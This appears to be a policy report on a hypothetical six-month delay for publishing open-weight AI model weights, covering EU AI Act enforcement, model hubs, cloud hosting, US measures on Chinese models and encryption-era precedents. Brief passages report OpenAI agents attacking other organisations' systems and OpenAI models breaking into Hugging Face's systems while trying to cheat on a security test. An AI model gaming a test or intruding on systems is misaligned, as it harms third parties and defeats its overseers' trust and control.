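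The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list ways to place a model on the market, including offering it through an API and uploading it for the first time to a public hub for direct download on the Union market. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the hub. Moonshot very probably placed Kimi K3 on the Union market when it posted the model on Hugging Face, where Europeans can download it.

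The law is less clear when a lab uses a hub that few Europeans visit. The Commission wants its examples read in line with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. Under those rules, an online offer counts if the seller targets customers in the EU, but not merely because Europeans can open the page. A lab that posted its weights only on a Chinese-language page of ModelScope could argue that it never offered them to the EU. A volunteer group might argue that it was not acting commercially. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle such questions authoritatively.

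### Excluding the Union

A developer can also try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. Suppose Larkspur supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a product and sells that in Germany. The Commission would normally treat Larkspur as the model's provider, because the product brings the model onto the EU market. But if Larkspur has ruled out distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for that market, the Canadian company becomes the provider instead.

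This helps the regulator, because it can enforce the Act against a company that sells products in Germany. The Canadian company would have to document a model it hadn't trained, and it would also be breaking Larkspur's licence. But the rule does little about people who download a model and build nothing to sell. If a student in Lyon runs the excluded model at home, no downstream company has placed anything on the market. The guidelines do not settle whether a public upload counts as placing the model on the market when the licence excludes Europeans but they can still download it. A regulator would have a good argument that it does.

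Modifying a model rarely makes someone its provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would need more than 10²⁵. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who posts an "uncensored" version would usually not take on a provider's duties.

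Meta has used licences that exclude the EU. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next models that handle both images and text from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment there. The licences for those models in Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and for Llama 4 (April 2025) granted no rights to individuals living in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply, and Meta's main complaint at the time was about data protection rules, so these exclusions are not evidence that Meta was avoiding a release mandate.

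Meta's exclusion depended on who the user was, regardless of where they ran the model. A Polish engineer on holiday in Canada had no licence, while an American company could use the model in its Dublin office. The terms also let Europeans use products that contained the model. The Commission's test requires a clear exclusion to cover integration into products for the EU market, so Meta's terms would probably fail it. Meta could then remain the provider when an American company sold such a product in Europe.

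A licence term lets Meta sue someone who uses the model without permission, if Meta finds out and cares enough to do so, but it does not stop anyone from downloading the files. Meta also put an access form in front of its official downloads, which could turn away people who gave a European address. But other users can repost the files without the form, and someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. A licence that excludes the home country should therefore count for very little under a staging mandate unless the developer also keeps the weights from the public everywhere else.

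### Representatives and open-source models

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The article's later paragraphs, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, let officials deal with the representative in addition to or instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and explain why to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

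The arrangement gives the AI Office a European contact for a foreign lab, but not someone in Europe to collect fines from, since the fines for breaches of a model provider's duties fall on the provider. The duty to resign gives the AI Office a useful warning, but a resignation also removes its local contact when it most needs one.

Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties. They need not appoint a representative or prepare technical documentation for officials and downstream companies, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly, excluding any licence that requires a separate commercial agreement above a certain scale. GLM-5.2's MIT licence would qualify, but Kimi K3's licence probably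 would not because of its revenue clause.

The exemption does not cover a model that presents systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then carry out all the ordinary duties, and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to the European Commission, the provider must notify officials within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. This notice can arrive before training ends, so a staging mandate could use the same rule to give officials time to act before publication.

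Some important models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and processed 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in its main training run, according to its technical report. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. DeepSeek has until August 2, 2027 to bring R1 into compliance, because it published the model before the duties took effect in August 2025.

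### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms. The EU's Digital Omnibus amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had just postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that they did not delay enforcement against model providers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

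The European Commission can demand information and test models. It can also request that a provider correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a process designed to escalate. Officials may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before they request measures, and they can make the provider's promises binding.

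This sequence would be too slow to stop most releases of weights. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.2's weights three days after it first offered access to the model. The Commission could ask a provider to keep a dangerous model at the API stage, but it would have to know about the model and act within days. A staging mandate would make publication unlawful even if the Commission made no request.

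The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received one, but did not name them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered how labs prevent the theft of their models, and that officials asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Some Chinese developers could fit this description, but the Commission has not identified any.

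The Commission has directed its public pressure at American companies with closed models. In September, after OpenAI's agents had misused or attacked other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions to both companies in November, along with an open letter urging the EU to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. As of early December, there was no public report that the Commission had used these powers to evaluate or withdraw a foreign developer's open-weight model, or to fine the developer over one.

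Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that no Chinese model developer was among the roughly 190 signatories of a voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content. The code does not cover releasing weights, so their absence is only weak evidence of how they would respond to a formal order.

The AI Office also has a small staff for its work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people as of July. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk reports that the open letter also asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

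### A lab with nothing in Europe

Petrel, another invented lab, is based in a country with no AI rules and has no office, assets or customers in the EU. It trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and posts the weights on Hugging Face under an MIT licence, hoping to attract API customers in Asia. It has not notified the Commission or appointed a representative. The Act very probably covers the upload, and the model is too large to qualify for the open-source exemption, so Petrel is in breach from the first day.

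The AI Office can ask Petrel in writing for its test results. If Petrel doesn't answer, the Commission can issue another request and then fine the company for ignoring it, according to Euractiv. But officials still won't have the results if Petrel never answers.

The AI Office can evaluate the model well because it can download the weights and run tests on its own computers. It needs Petrel's cooperation only for material that isn't public, such as training records or a stronger model that Petrel has not released. The AI Office could warn hospitals and software companies about what it finds, which might be the most useful thing it does in this case.

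A withdrawal request would achieve much less, because Petrel could ignore it, and even if Petrel deleted its page, the copies people had already downloaded would remain. An order to Hugging Face would be a separate measure.

The maximum fine would be €15 million, because 3% of turnover is higher only for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission would have nothing to seize, and the courts in Petrel's country would probably refuse to collect the fine. But Petrel couldn't safely open an office in Paris while the fine was unpaid, and a European company that wanted to buy Petrel would have to deal with the debt.

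Now suppose that Larkspur is also based outside the EU and publishes weights in the same way as Petrel, but earns €200 million of its €2 billion annual turnover from European API customers.

| Power | Petrel, with nothing in the EU | Larkspur, with €200 million in EU revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Petrel can ignore it | Larkspur will probably answer, because silence puts its European business at risk |
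| Evaluation | Possible with the public weights | Possible, and Larkspur can also provide records and unreleased versions |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | At best, Petrel deletes its own page | Larkspur can also suspend its European API, but cannot recall the weights |
| Fine | Up to €15 million, probably uncollectable | Up to €60 million, which the Commission could collect from European assets and payments |

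Larkspur would probably pay or comply, since leaving the EU would cost it €200 million in revenue every year. If it earned only €5 million there, it might leave instead. A foreign company's assets and expected earnings in Europe therefore limit the Commission's leverage over it. That leverage can be substantial even over a Chinese developer. Huxiu reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen into its industrial software, so Alibaba has European business to lose.

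Larkspur could also reduce its exposure to fines by having a foreign subsidiary release the model. The Act treats a company as the provider if it has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name. If the subsidiary qualified as the provider and had no revenue, it could argue that the maximum fine was €15 million instead of €60 million. This is another reason for a staging mandate to base fines on the whole group's revenue.

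If the EU adopted a six-month mandate that applied only when a developer placed weights on the Union market, Larkspur could comply by excluding Europeans for six months and publishing everywhere else immediately. Copies would probably reach Europe the same day. To preserve the delay, the EU would have to make Larkspur withhold the weights worldwide as a condition of selling in Europe. With €200 million a year at stake, Larkspur might well agree, but other governments could object that the EU was deciding what their citizens may download.

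## Can model hubs and hosting companies enforce the mandate?

The European Commission has almost no leverage over Petrel, but Petrel's files are on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face has offices, staff and customers that courts can reach. Governments often regulate an intermediary when they can't reach the person who broke the rule. For a staging mandate, the main intermediaries are the hubs that distribute weights and the cloud companies that rent out chips to run them. A hub can stop an early release if it acts before anyone downloads the files, but after that it can only make copies harder to find. Cloud companies keep some control over the largest models even after publication, because few users own enough hardware to run them.

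### What a hub can control

In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) studied hubs, which they call model marketplaces, as a new kind of platform for user-generated content. They saw Hugging Face, which had more than 300,000 model repositories by August 2023, as a potential chokepoint for AI policy.

Uploaders need accounts, so a hub can check who they are and suspend them. It can require visitors to log in, accept terms or wait for the developer's approval before downloading a model. It can also delete the files or block downloads from particular countries.

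A hub can recognise an exact copy of a known file by its fingerprint, a short string of characters that a hash function computes from the file. Identical files have the same fingerprint, so the hub can refuse a banned file without examining what the model does. But changing one of GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters would produce a completely different fingerprint.

Hugging Face had to decide how to use these controls in June 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. He had trained this language model on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan, then used it to post over 30,000 messages there. Gorwa and Veale report that the company had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the tools for running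 it on the site. The staff eventually blocked access completely, but the model had already been available to download for at least three days.

Delangue's offer separated storing a model from running it. Hugging Face also rents customers hardware to run the models it stores, and it can end that service at any time.

### Which courts can reach Hugging Face and ModelScope

Hugging Face is a Delaware corporation with an office in Paris, and Gorwa and Veale list its jurisdiction as both the United States and France. American courts can order the company to remove a file for everyone, and French courts can reach its staff and assets in France. Nine of the eleven marketplaces in Gorwa and Veale's November 2023 list were at least partly American, so a law requiring hubs to enforce the mandate would cover far more of the market if the United States adopted it than if, say, Canada did.

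Their list does not include ModelScope, which Alibaba runs from China and launched in 2022 with the China Computer Federation, a professional society. Chinese regulators could make Alibaba delete a model quickly. An American or European official who asked Alibaba to remove a Chinese lab's lawful release would probably fail without threatening the company's other business, such as its cloud work with Siemens. Few governments would start a trade dispute that large to delay a model's release by six months.

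### The law on hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content that its users upload, as long as the host removes the content promptly once it knows about it. Under the Act's notice-and-action system, hosts must give people a way to report such content, and a sufficiently clear report counts as knowledge. Authorities can order a host to remove specific content, but they can't require it to monitor everything its users store.

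Illegal content includes anything that breaks EU law or a member state's valid national law. Gorwa and Veale argue that a host could therefore be liable for a model that reproduces illegal material from its training data, if someone notifies the host and it fails to act. The same rules are harder to apply to Petrel, because a host can't tell from Petrel's page whether Petrel has notified the Commission or tested its model properly. Hosts could apply a staging mandate more easily, because they could compare a model's publication date with the date its API opened.

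An EU country would have trouble imposing such a duty alone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a member state can't impose general duties on online platforms established in another member state. A German hub law might therefore not bind a hub established in France, and an EU-wide law would be much safer.

American law gives hosts more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. This would probably defeat most private lawsuits against Hugging Face over user-uploaded models. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property, and Congress can add more exceptions.

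Congress already requires hosts to remove certain kinds of material. A host that wants protection from copyright claims must remove infringing files after a valid notice. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and must make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". Congress could adapt these rules for model weights, but 48 hours would be far too long, and modified copies would be harder to identify than identical ones.

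Hubs also have their own rules. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that Hugging Face's policy forbids content that enables harassment or sexual exploitation, and that enforcement depends on user reports and moderation at a very large scale. These policies are about harmful uses, so a powerful general-purpose model published two months early might not break any of them.

### A hub duty for the six-month mandate

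A legislature could extend the hypothetical mandate to require hubs to check that a covered model has completed its API stage before they publish it, remove early releases when the regulator notifies them, and block domestic users from early releases that remain available abroad.

The check before publication should not require hubs to judge a model's safety. When Larkspur opened its API, it would register the model with the regulator and receive an earliest publication date. When Larkspur uploaded the weights, Hugging Face would look up that date and confirm that the account belonged to Larkspur. Larkspur could also file fingerprints of its weights, which reveal nothing useful about the weights, so that hubs could refuse exact copies from anyone else, such as an employee who leaked them. If Larkspur kept training the model, as Mistral did with Large 4, it would have to file new fingerprints.

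Hubs also need a way to spot a covered model that nobody has registered. They can't measure capability at upload, but they can count parameters. The law might require a registration number for any model with more than 500 billion parameters, and let the regulator extend the requirement to smaller models that are just as capable. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would both need a number, while almost every hobbyist's upload would be far below the threshold. Fine-tuning and most compression methods leave the parameter count unchanged, so the size test would also catch many altered copies that a fingerprint missed. Once the original model's waiting period ended, derived versions could use the same registration.

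A harder choice is whether the duty should cover foreign developers. If it did, Moonshot, which first offered access to Kimi K3 in July 2026, would have had to wait until January 2027 to put the model on Hugging Face, but it could still have published on ModelScope in July. If the duty covered only domestic developers, the hub could help block leaks and releases through Larkspur's affiliates, but users could still download foreign substitutes from the same website.

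Removal on notice has to be fast to be of much use. A well-equipped user can copy GLM-5.2 in about 20 minutes, so even a four-hour deadline would not stop everyone. Removal would still reduce the number of copies and stop the hub from recommending the model to everyone who searches for it. The developer should be able to contest a notice, but the files should stay down while the regulator decides, because publication can't be undone and a wrongful removal delays it by only a few days.

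Blocking users in the country with the mandate would let Hugging Face keep an early foreign release available to people elsewhere. The block would work best for business customers, whose billing addresses the hub already has. Visitors can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country.

| Duty | Exact copies on a home hub | Altered copies on a home hub | Foreign hubs | Peer-to-peer sharing |
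|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check before publication | Stops nearly all | Stops most large ones through the size test | No effect unless the hub has business at home | No effect |
| Removal on notice | Fast, because the hub can match fingerprints | Slower, because someone has to find each one | Depends on the hub's goodwill or its home country's law | No operator to notify |
| Blocking home users | Stops casual users | Stops casual users if the hub has identified the copy | Internet providers would have to block the whole site | Little effect |

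The hub could catch more altered copies by comparing the parameters themselves, since a fine-tuned model usually stays close to the original. But no hub has the original weights during the API stage. The regulator could ask Larkspur for a statistical summary of the weights that allowed a rough match, though this would cause some false alarms and might reveal something valuable. In Europe, screening every upload this way could also conflict with the ban on general monitoring.

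Peer-to-peer networks, such as the one that spread Mistral's first model, have no central operator, so officials would have to pursue individual users or the sites that publish links. Gorwa and Veale's list already included a peer-to-peer marketplace in an unknown jurisdiction, with no content policy. The largest models take a long time to download this way. On a reasonable home connection of 100 megabits a second, GLM-5.2's 1.51 terabytes would take about 34 hours. That delay would discourage casual users but is unlikely to deter a criminal group.

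### What happened after hubs removed models

The best evidence on removal comes from image models, especially those on Civitai, an American hub for them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hubs for image models that openly advertised uses the hubs' policies prohibited or restricted, mainly sexual content and copying protected characters. It found 23,947 such models, counting copies on different hubs separately. The hubs themselves had mirrored about 41% of these from other hubs, and about 12% remained available after their original hubs had banned them.

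The 12% is a share of all the harmful models in the study, so it doesn't measure the proportion of banned models that survived. A model that disappeared from every hub would not be in the count. But the study shows that a ban on one hub often leaves a working copy on another.

The copying can also be quick. Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, and the next day harmful models from Civitai appeared in bulk on an archive site that publishes no content policy. They made up 79% of the archive's harmful models dated to that month. Wang and colleagues also found that the number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so the stricter rules did not obviously reduce supply even there.

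Civitai banned models that imitate real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* cites a report that users then moved about 5,000 such models to Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face's policy restricts harmful uses of such models. If a staging mandate covered only one hub, users could likewise move models to another, so the mandate should apply to all the hubs a country can reach.

These findings probably overstate how easily a frontier language model would survive removal. About 95% of the models Wang and colleagues found were small add-ons to other models, often a few hundred megabytes or less, and a volunteer can archive thousands of those cheaply. Trillion-parameter models would cost far more to store and serve. But many more people, including companies with plenty of storage, would want to copy a famous new language model.

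There is less evidence about blocking by country. In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from Britain rather than bear the cost of complying with the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms assess and reduce the risks of illegal and harmful content. Proton, a VPN company, reported that its hourly sign-ups from Britain rose by more than 1,400% that week, as the Act's age checks took effect. Most of the new users probably wanted to reach pornography sites, but a VPN also gets round a block on models. A small hub that faced a costly staging duty might likewise block visitors from the country that imposed it, and its files would still be available abroad and to anyone in that country who used a VPN.

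China's block on Hugging Face is a stronger measure than enforcement by the hub itself. Internet providers in China have made the site unreachable since 2023, but many Chinese developers still download models from ModelScope or unofficial mirrors.

### How much hardware a large model needs

Someone who has downloaded a large model still needs somewhere to run it, which gives governments a second point of control. The memory that the weights occupy is easy to estimate:

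memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users compress them to 8 or 4 bits with some loss of quality. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits needs 2 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1 trillion bytes of memory, or about 1 terabyte. A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes, about a thirtieth of that.

Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. These chips usually come eight to a server, which gives 1,128 gigabytes, so the compressed model fits with 128 to spare. A running model needs that spare memory to hold data about the text it is processing, and the amount it needs grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once.

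| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | H200 chips needed for the 4-bit weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.5 TB | 0.38 TB | 3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | 4 |
| Hypothetical model | 2 trillion | 4 TB | 1 TB | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 10 |

An eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a mid-sized company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford but most individuals could not. Renting one costs tens of dollars an hour, so most people who wanted to use a 2-trillion-parameter model during the waiting period would do so through a cloud company.

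An ordinary server can run such a model more cheaply, but slowly, by holding the weights in its main memory, which is larger and slower than the memory on AI chips. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which reduces the slowdown. Slow operation might be enough to write one piece of malicious code, but it would seriously hinder an attack that used hundreds of copies of a model at once.

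The hardware constraint will also weaken over time as developers fit the same capability into smaller models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes compression onto consumer hardware as one way powerful AI is moving beyond the reach of rules written for large data centres. This matters less for a mandate that lasts six months per model than for a permanent ban, because the hardware only has to be scarce until the waiting period ends.

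### Duties on cloud hosts

One of the two services cloud companies sell is managed hosting, in which the company installs a model itself and sells access through an API. Seven companies did this with Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. A company that hosts a model this way knows which model it is selling, so the mandate could forbid it to offer an early release until the waiting period ended. Officials could check its price list for compliance.

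A legislature might permit managed hosting because it is a form of API access, the kind of release the mandate calls for during the first six months. If a foreign lab had already published the weights, letting American cloud companies host the model under monitoring might be safer than pushing customers to download it. A sensible rule could allow hosting if the company kept the developer's safeguards or replaced them with better ones, and recorded who used the model.

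In June, the think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the Commerce Department publish best practices for security testing by cloud companies that deploy models from untrusted developers. These practices would be voluntary and would address hidden flaws in a model more than the timing of its release.

Cloud companies also rent out bare chips, on which customers install whatever they like. The company may know who the customer is and how many chips it uses, but not which model it runs. Ansari discusses proposals to make cloud companies verify customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Those checks are easier to apply to a few customers with long training runs than to huge numbers of small requests to run models. Inspecting the requests themselves would seriously intrude on privacy, particularly for a hospital or law firm that chose its own copy of a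 model to keep its data confidential.

For companies that rent out chips, the most practical duty would be to forbid running covered early releases in their customer contracts and to act on breaches they learn about. This would work on corporate customers that expect audits, but poorly on customers who lie.

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of AI models, and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. However, the ratings assume a cooperative major commercial provider. None of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs models itself. Fine-tuning removes safeguards inside the model, but controls outside it, such as the host's filters and account checks, can survive, though only while the user stays on that host.

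### Duties on business users

A government could also forbid companies to use an early release in their products. The rule would apply wherever a company got the weights, including downloads from ModelScope and copies on private servers. Companies have staff who might report a breach, and they usually don't want to explain to customers and insurers why they are using illegal software.

It is hard to find out which models companies use. A November 20 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China explains that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and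 another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so investigators would have found no contracts or invoices.

Even a company's own customers may not know which model its product is built on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report found that Anysphere had built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

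DoorDash's evidence suggests that a use rule would need to stop companies from adopting a covered early release in the first place. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. It could switch away from most of them almost immediately, but replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. The waiting period in the hypothetical mandate is also six months, so an order to remove an early release from such a system could expire before the company had complied. The rule would also need a public list of covered early releases that companies' engineers could check before adopting a model.

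### American proposals on Chinese models

In 2026 the United States debated most of these measures as responses to Chinese competition and alleged theft. On July 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". It seemed certain to Uren that the administration would list some Chinese companies.

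Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Zhou describes a narrower response that consists of technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes one such measure, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

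Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would do little to delay its releases. A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips and software, but it would not generally forbid Americans from downloading what Moonshot publishes. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, is already on the list. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer as saying that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier.

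Treasury sanctions would be harsher, because Americans generally may not do business with a sanctioned company. A hub that hosts the company's official account might be doing so. But the main sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloads would be lawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. For example, the defence budget law of December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

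In September, the administration was reportedly still considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The 2025 version that Axios reported also required hosts to guarantee the models' security, which no company can honestly do for a large AI model, even its own. Most hosts would probably drop Chinese models, which would effectively ban them for customers who couldn't run the models themselves. For a staging mandate, it would make more sense to hold a host liable for harm only if it offered a covered model before the permitted date or ignored known misuse.

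The Republican House chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, want a broader set of measures. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they began the investigation in April and also asked whether American companies had a good open-weight alternative. The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Bot Mutiny adds that the federal ban would allow narrow waivers.

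None of the recommendations was law in early December, and they would restrict models based on where they came from, regardless of when or how their developers released them. Two of them, a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, would help a staging mandate more than the bans would. With both, an inspector could find out whether a delivery app contained an early release without having to search the company's servers.

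### Cost, competition and research

Businesses object to restrictions on open-weight models mainly because the models save them money. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made this argument to lawmakers in December. Even the House chairs acknowledge in their letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that Chinese models can offer lower costs and greater customisation. Like the Y Combinator letter, this is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a six-month wait.

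Others object on grounds of competition. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that if customers decide the best closed models aren't worth their price and switch to open ones, the market is working as it should. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares such bans with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. A hub duty could also harm competition because checking uploads costs a small hub proportionately more than it costs Hugging Face. A public register and a simple size test would keep that cost down.

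Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users, which would destroy the core of open access. The duties above would avoid most of this problem if hubs checked the identities only of people uploading very large models, not of downloaders. Blocking users in the home country, however, works properly only if the hub knows who is downloading, so a legislature that cares about anonymous access might reasonably leave out that requirement.

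The objection about research and security is harder to answer. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Z.ai had published the model's weights only the month before, so a six-month use ban would have prevented Hugging Face from using it. Any such ban should exempt security teams and researchers from the start, so that they don't have to apply for an exemption during an attack.

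MacCarthy disputes the broader claim that bans are pointless, comparing them to laws against guns and copyright infringement, which change how most people behave even though some people break them. Ordinary companies would avoid an outlawed model, as they avoid other goods on the dark web. A rule can therefore affect commercial use even if it can't stop every download.

But a staging mandate is mainly meant to delay misuse, and ordinary businesses are not the main concern. Restrictions on hubs and hosts would stop some careless or poorly equipped attackers, who rely on whatever is easiest to find and rent. They would do much less to stop organised groups and people abroad. The House report's foreword describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool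 powered by a DeepSeek model. An American rule on hosting or business use would not have stopped an attacker who already had the weights or used a provider in another country.

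## What happened when earlier rules tried to hold back digital files?

The United States tried to stop the spread of encryption software, designs for printable guns and a cryptocurrency tool, and failed each time. Unlike those rules, which had no end date, a staging mandate has to hold for only six months, so it also matters how long each rule delayed a file's spread.

### Encryption in the 1990s

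For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a government licence. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which encrypts email, in June 1991. Copies soon reached other countries. In a declaration on the website of the digital rights group EFF, Zimmermann says he wanted Americans to have the software before a proposed law made it illegal, and gave it away "to inoculate the body politic". Developers with months of warning could likewise rush to release models before a staged-release mandate took effect, so the mandate should cover any model still unreleased on the day the government announces it.

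Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges.

The rules also did not cover printed books. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook that contained encryption source code (the human-readable text of a program), but not a disk with the same code. New regulations in December 1996 kept the distinction. Karn (1997) quotes them in an email, which shows that the government reserved the option to control printed code that a scanner could read.

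Zimmermann's company used the gap anyway. Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, recalls that the company planned to print PGP's source code in OCR-B, a typeface that scanners read easily. Activists bought the books in mid-June 1997 and took all 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages, to Norway for scanning, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. By mid-August, about two months later, the code was on a University of Oslo website. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* reports that a copy had appeared on a Dutch site before then, though nobody had claimed that its export was legal.

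Some companies avoided the controls by getting their encryption from abroad. In 1997 Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell software written by Elvis+, a Moscow company in which it held a 10% stake. The Commerce Department investigated whether Sun had given Elvis+ technical help, and Sun delayed the product. RSA Data Security was more careful when it opened a subsidiary in Brisbane in 1999. It built the subsidiary around two Australian programmers who had already written a popular encryption library, and kept its American engineers out of the work. This is the closest precedent for a Larkspur affiliate that trains its own model, but RSA's subsidiary needed very little from its parent because two people could write the core of the product.

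Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. The State Department had refused him permission to export his encryption code and an academic paper describing it, as an essay in Lawfare recounts. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. It found that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning that it required people to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

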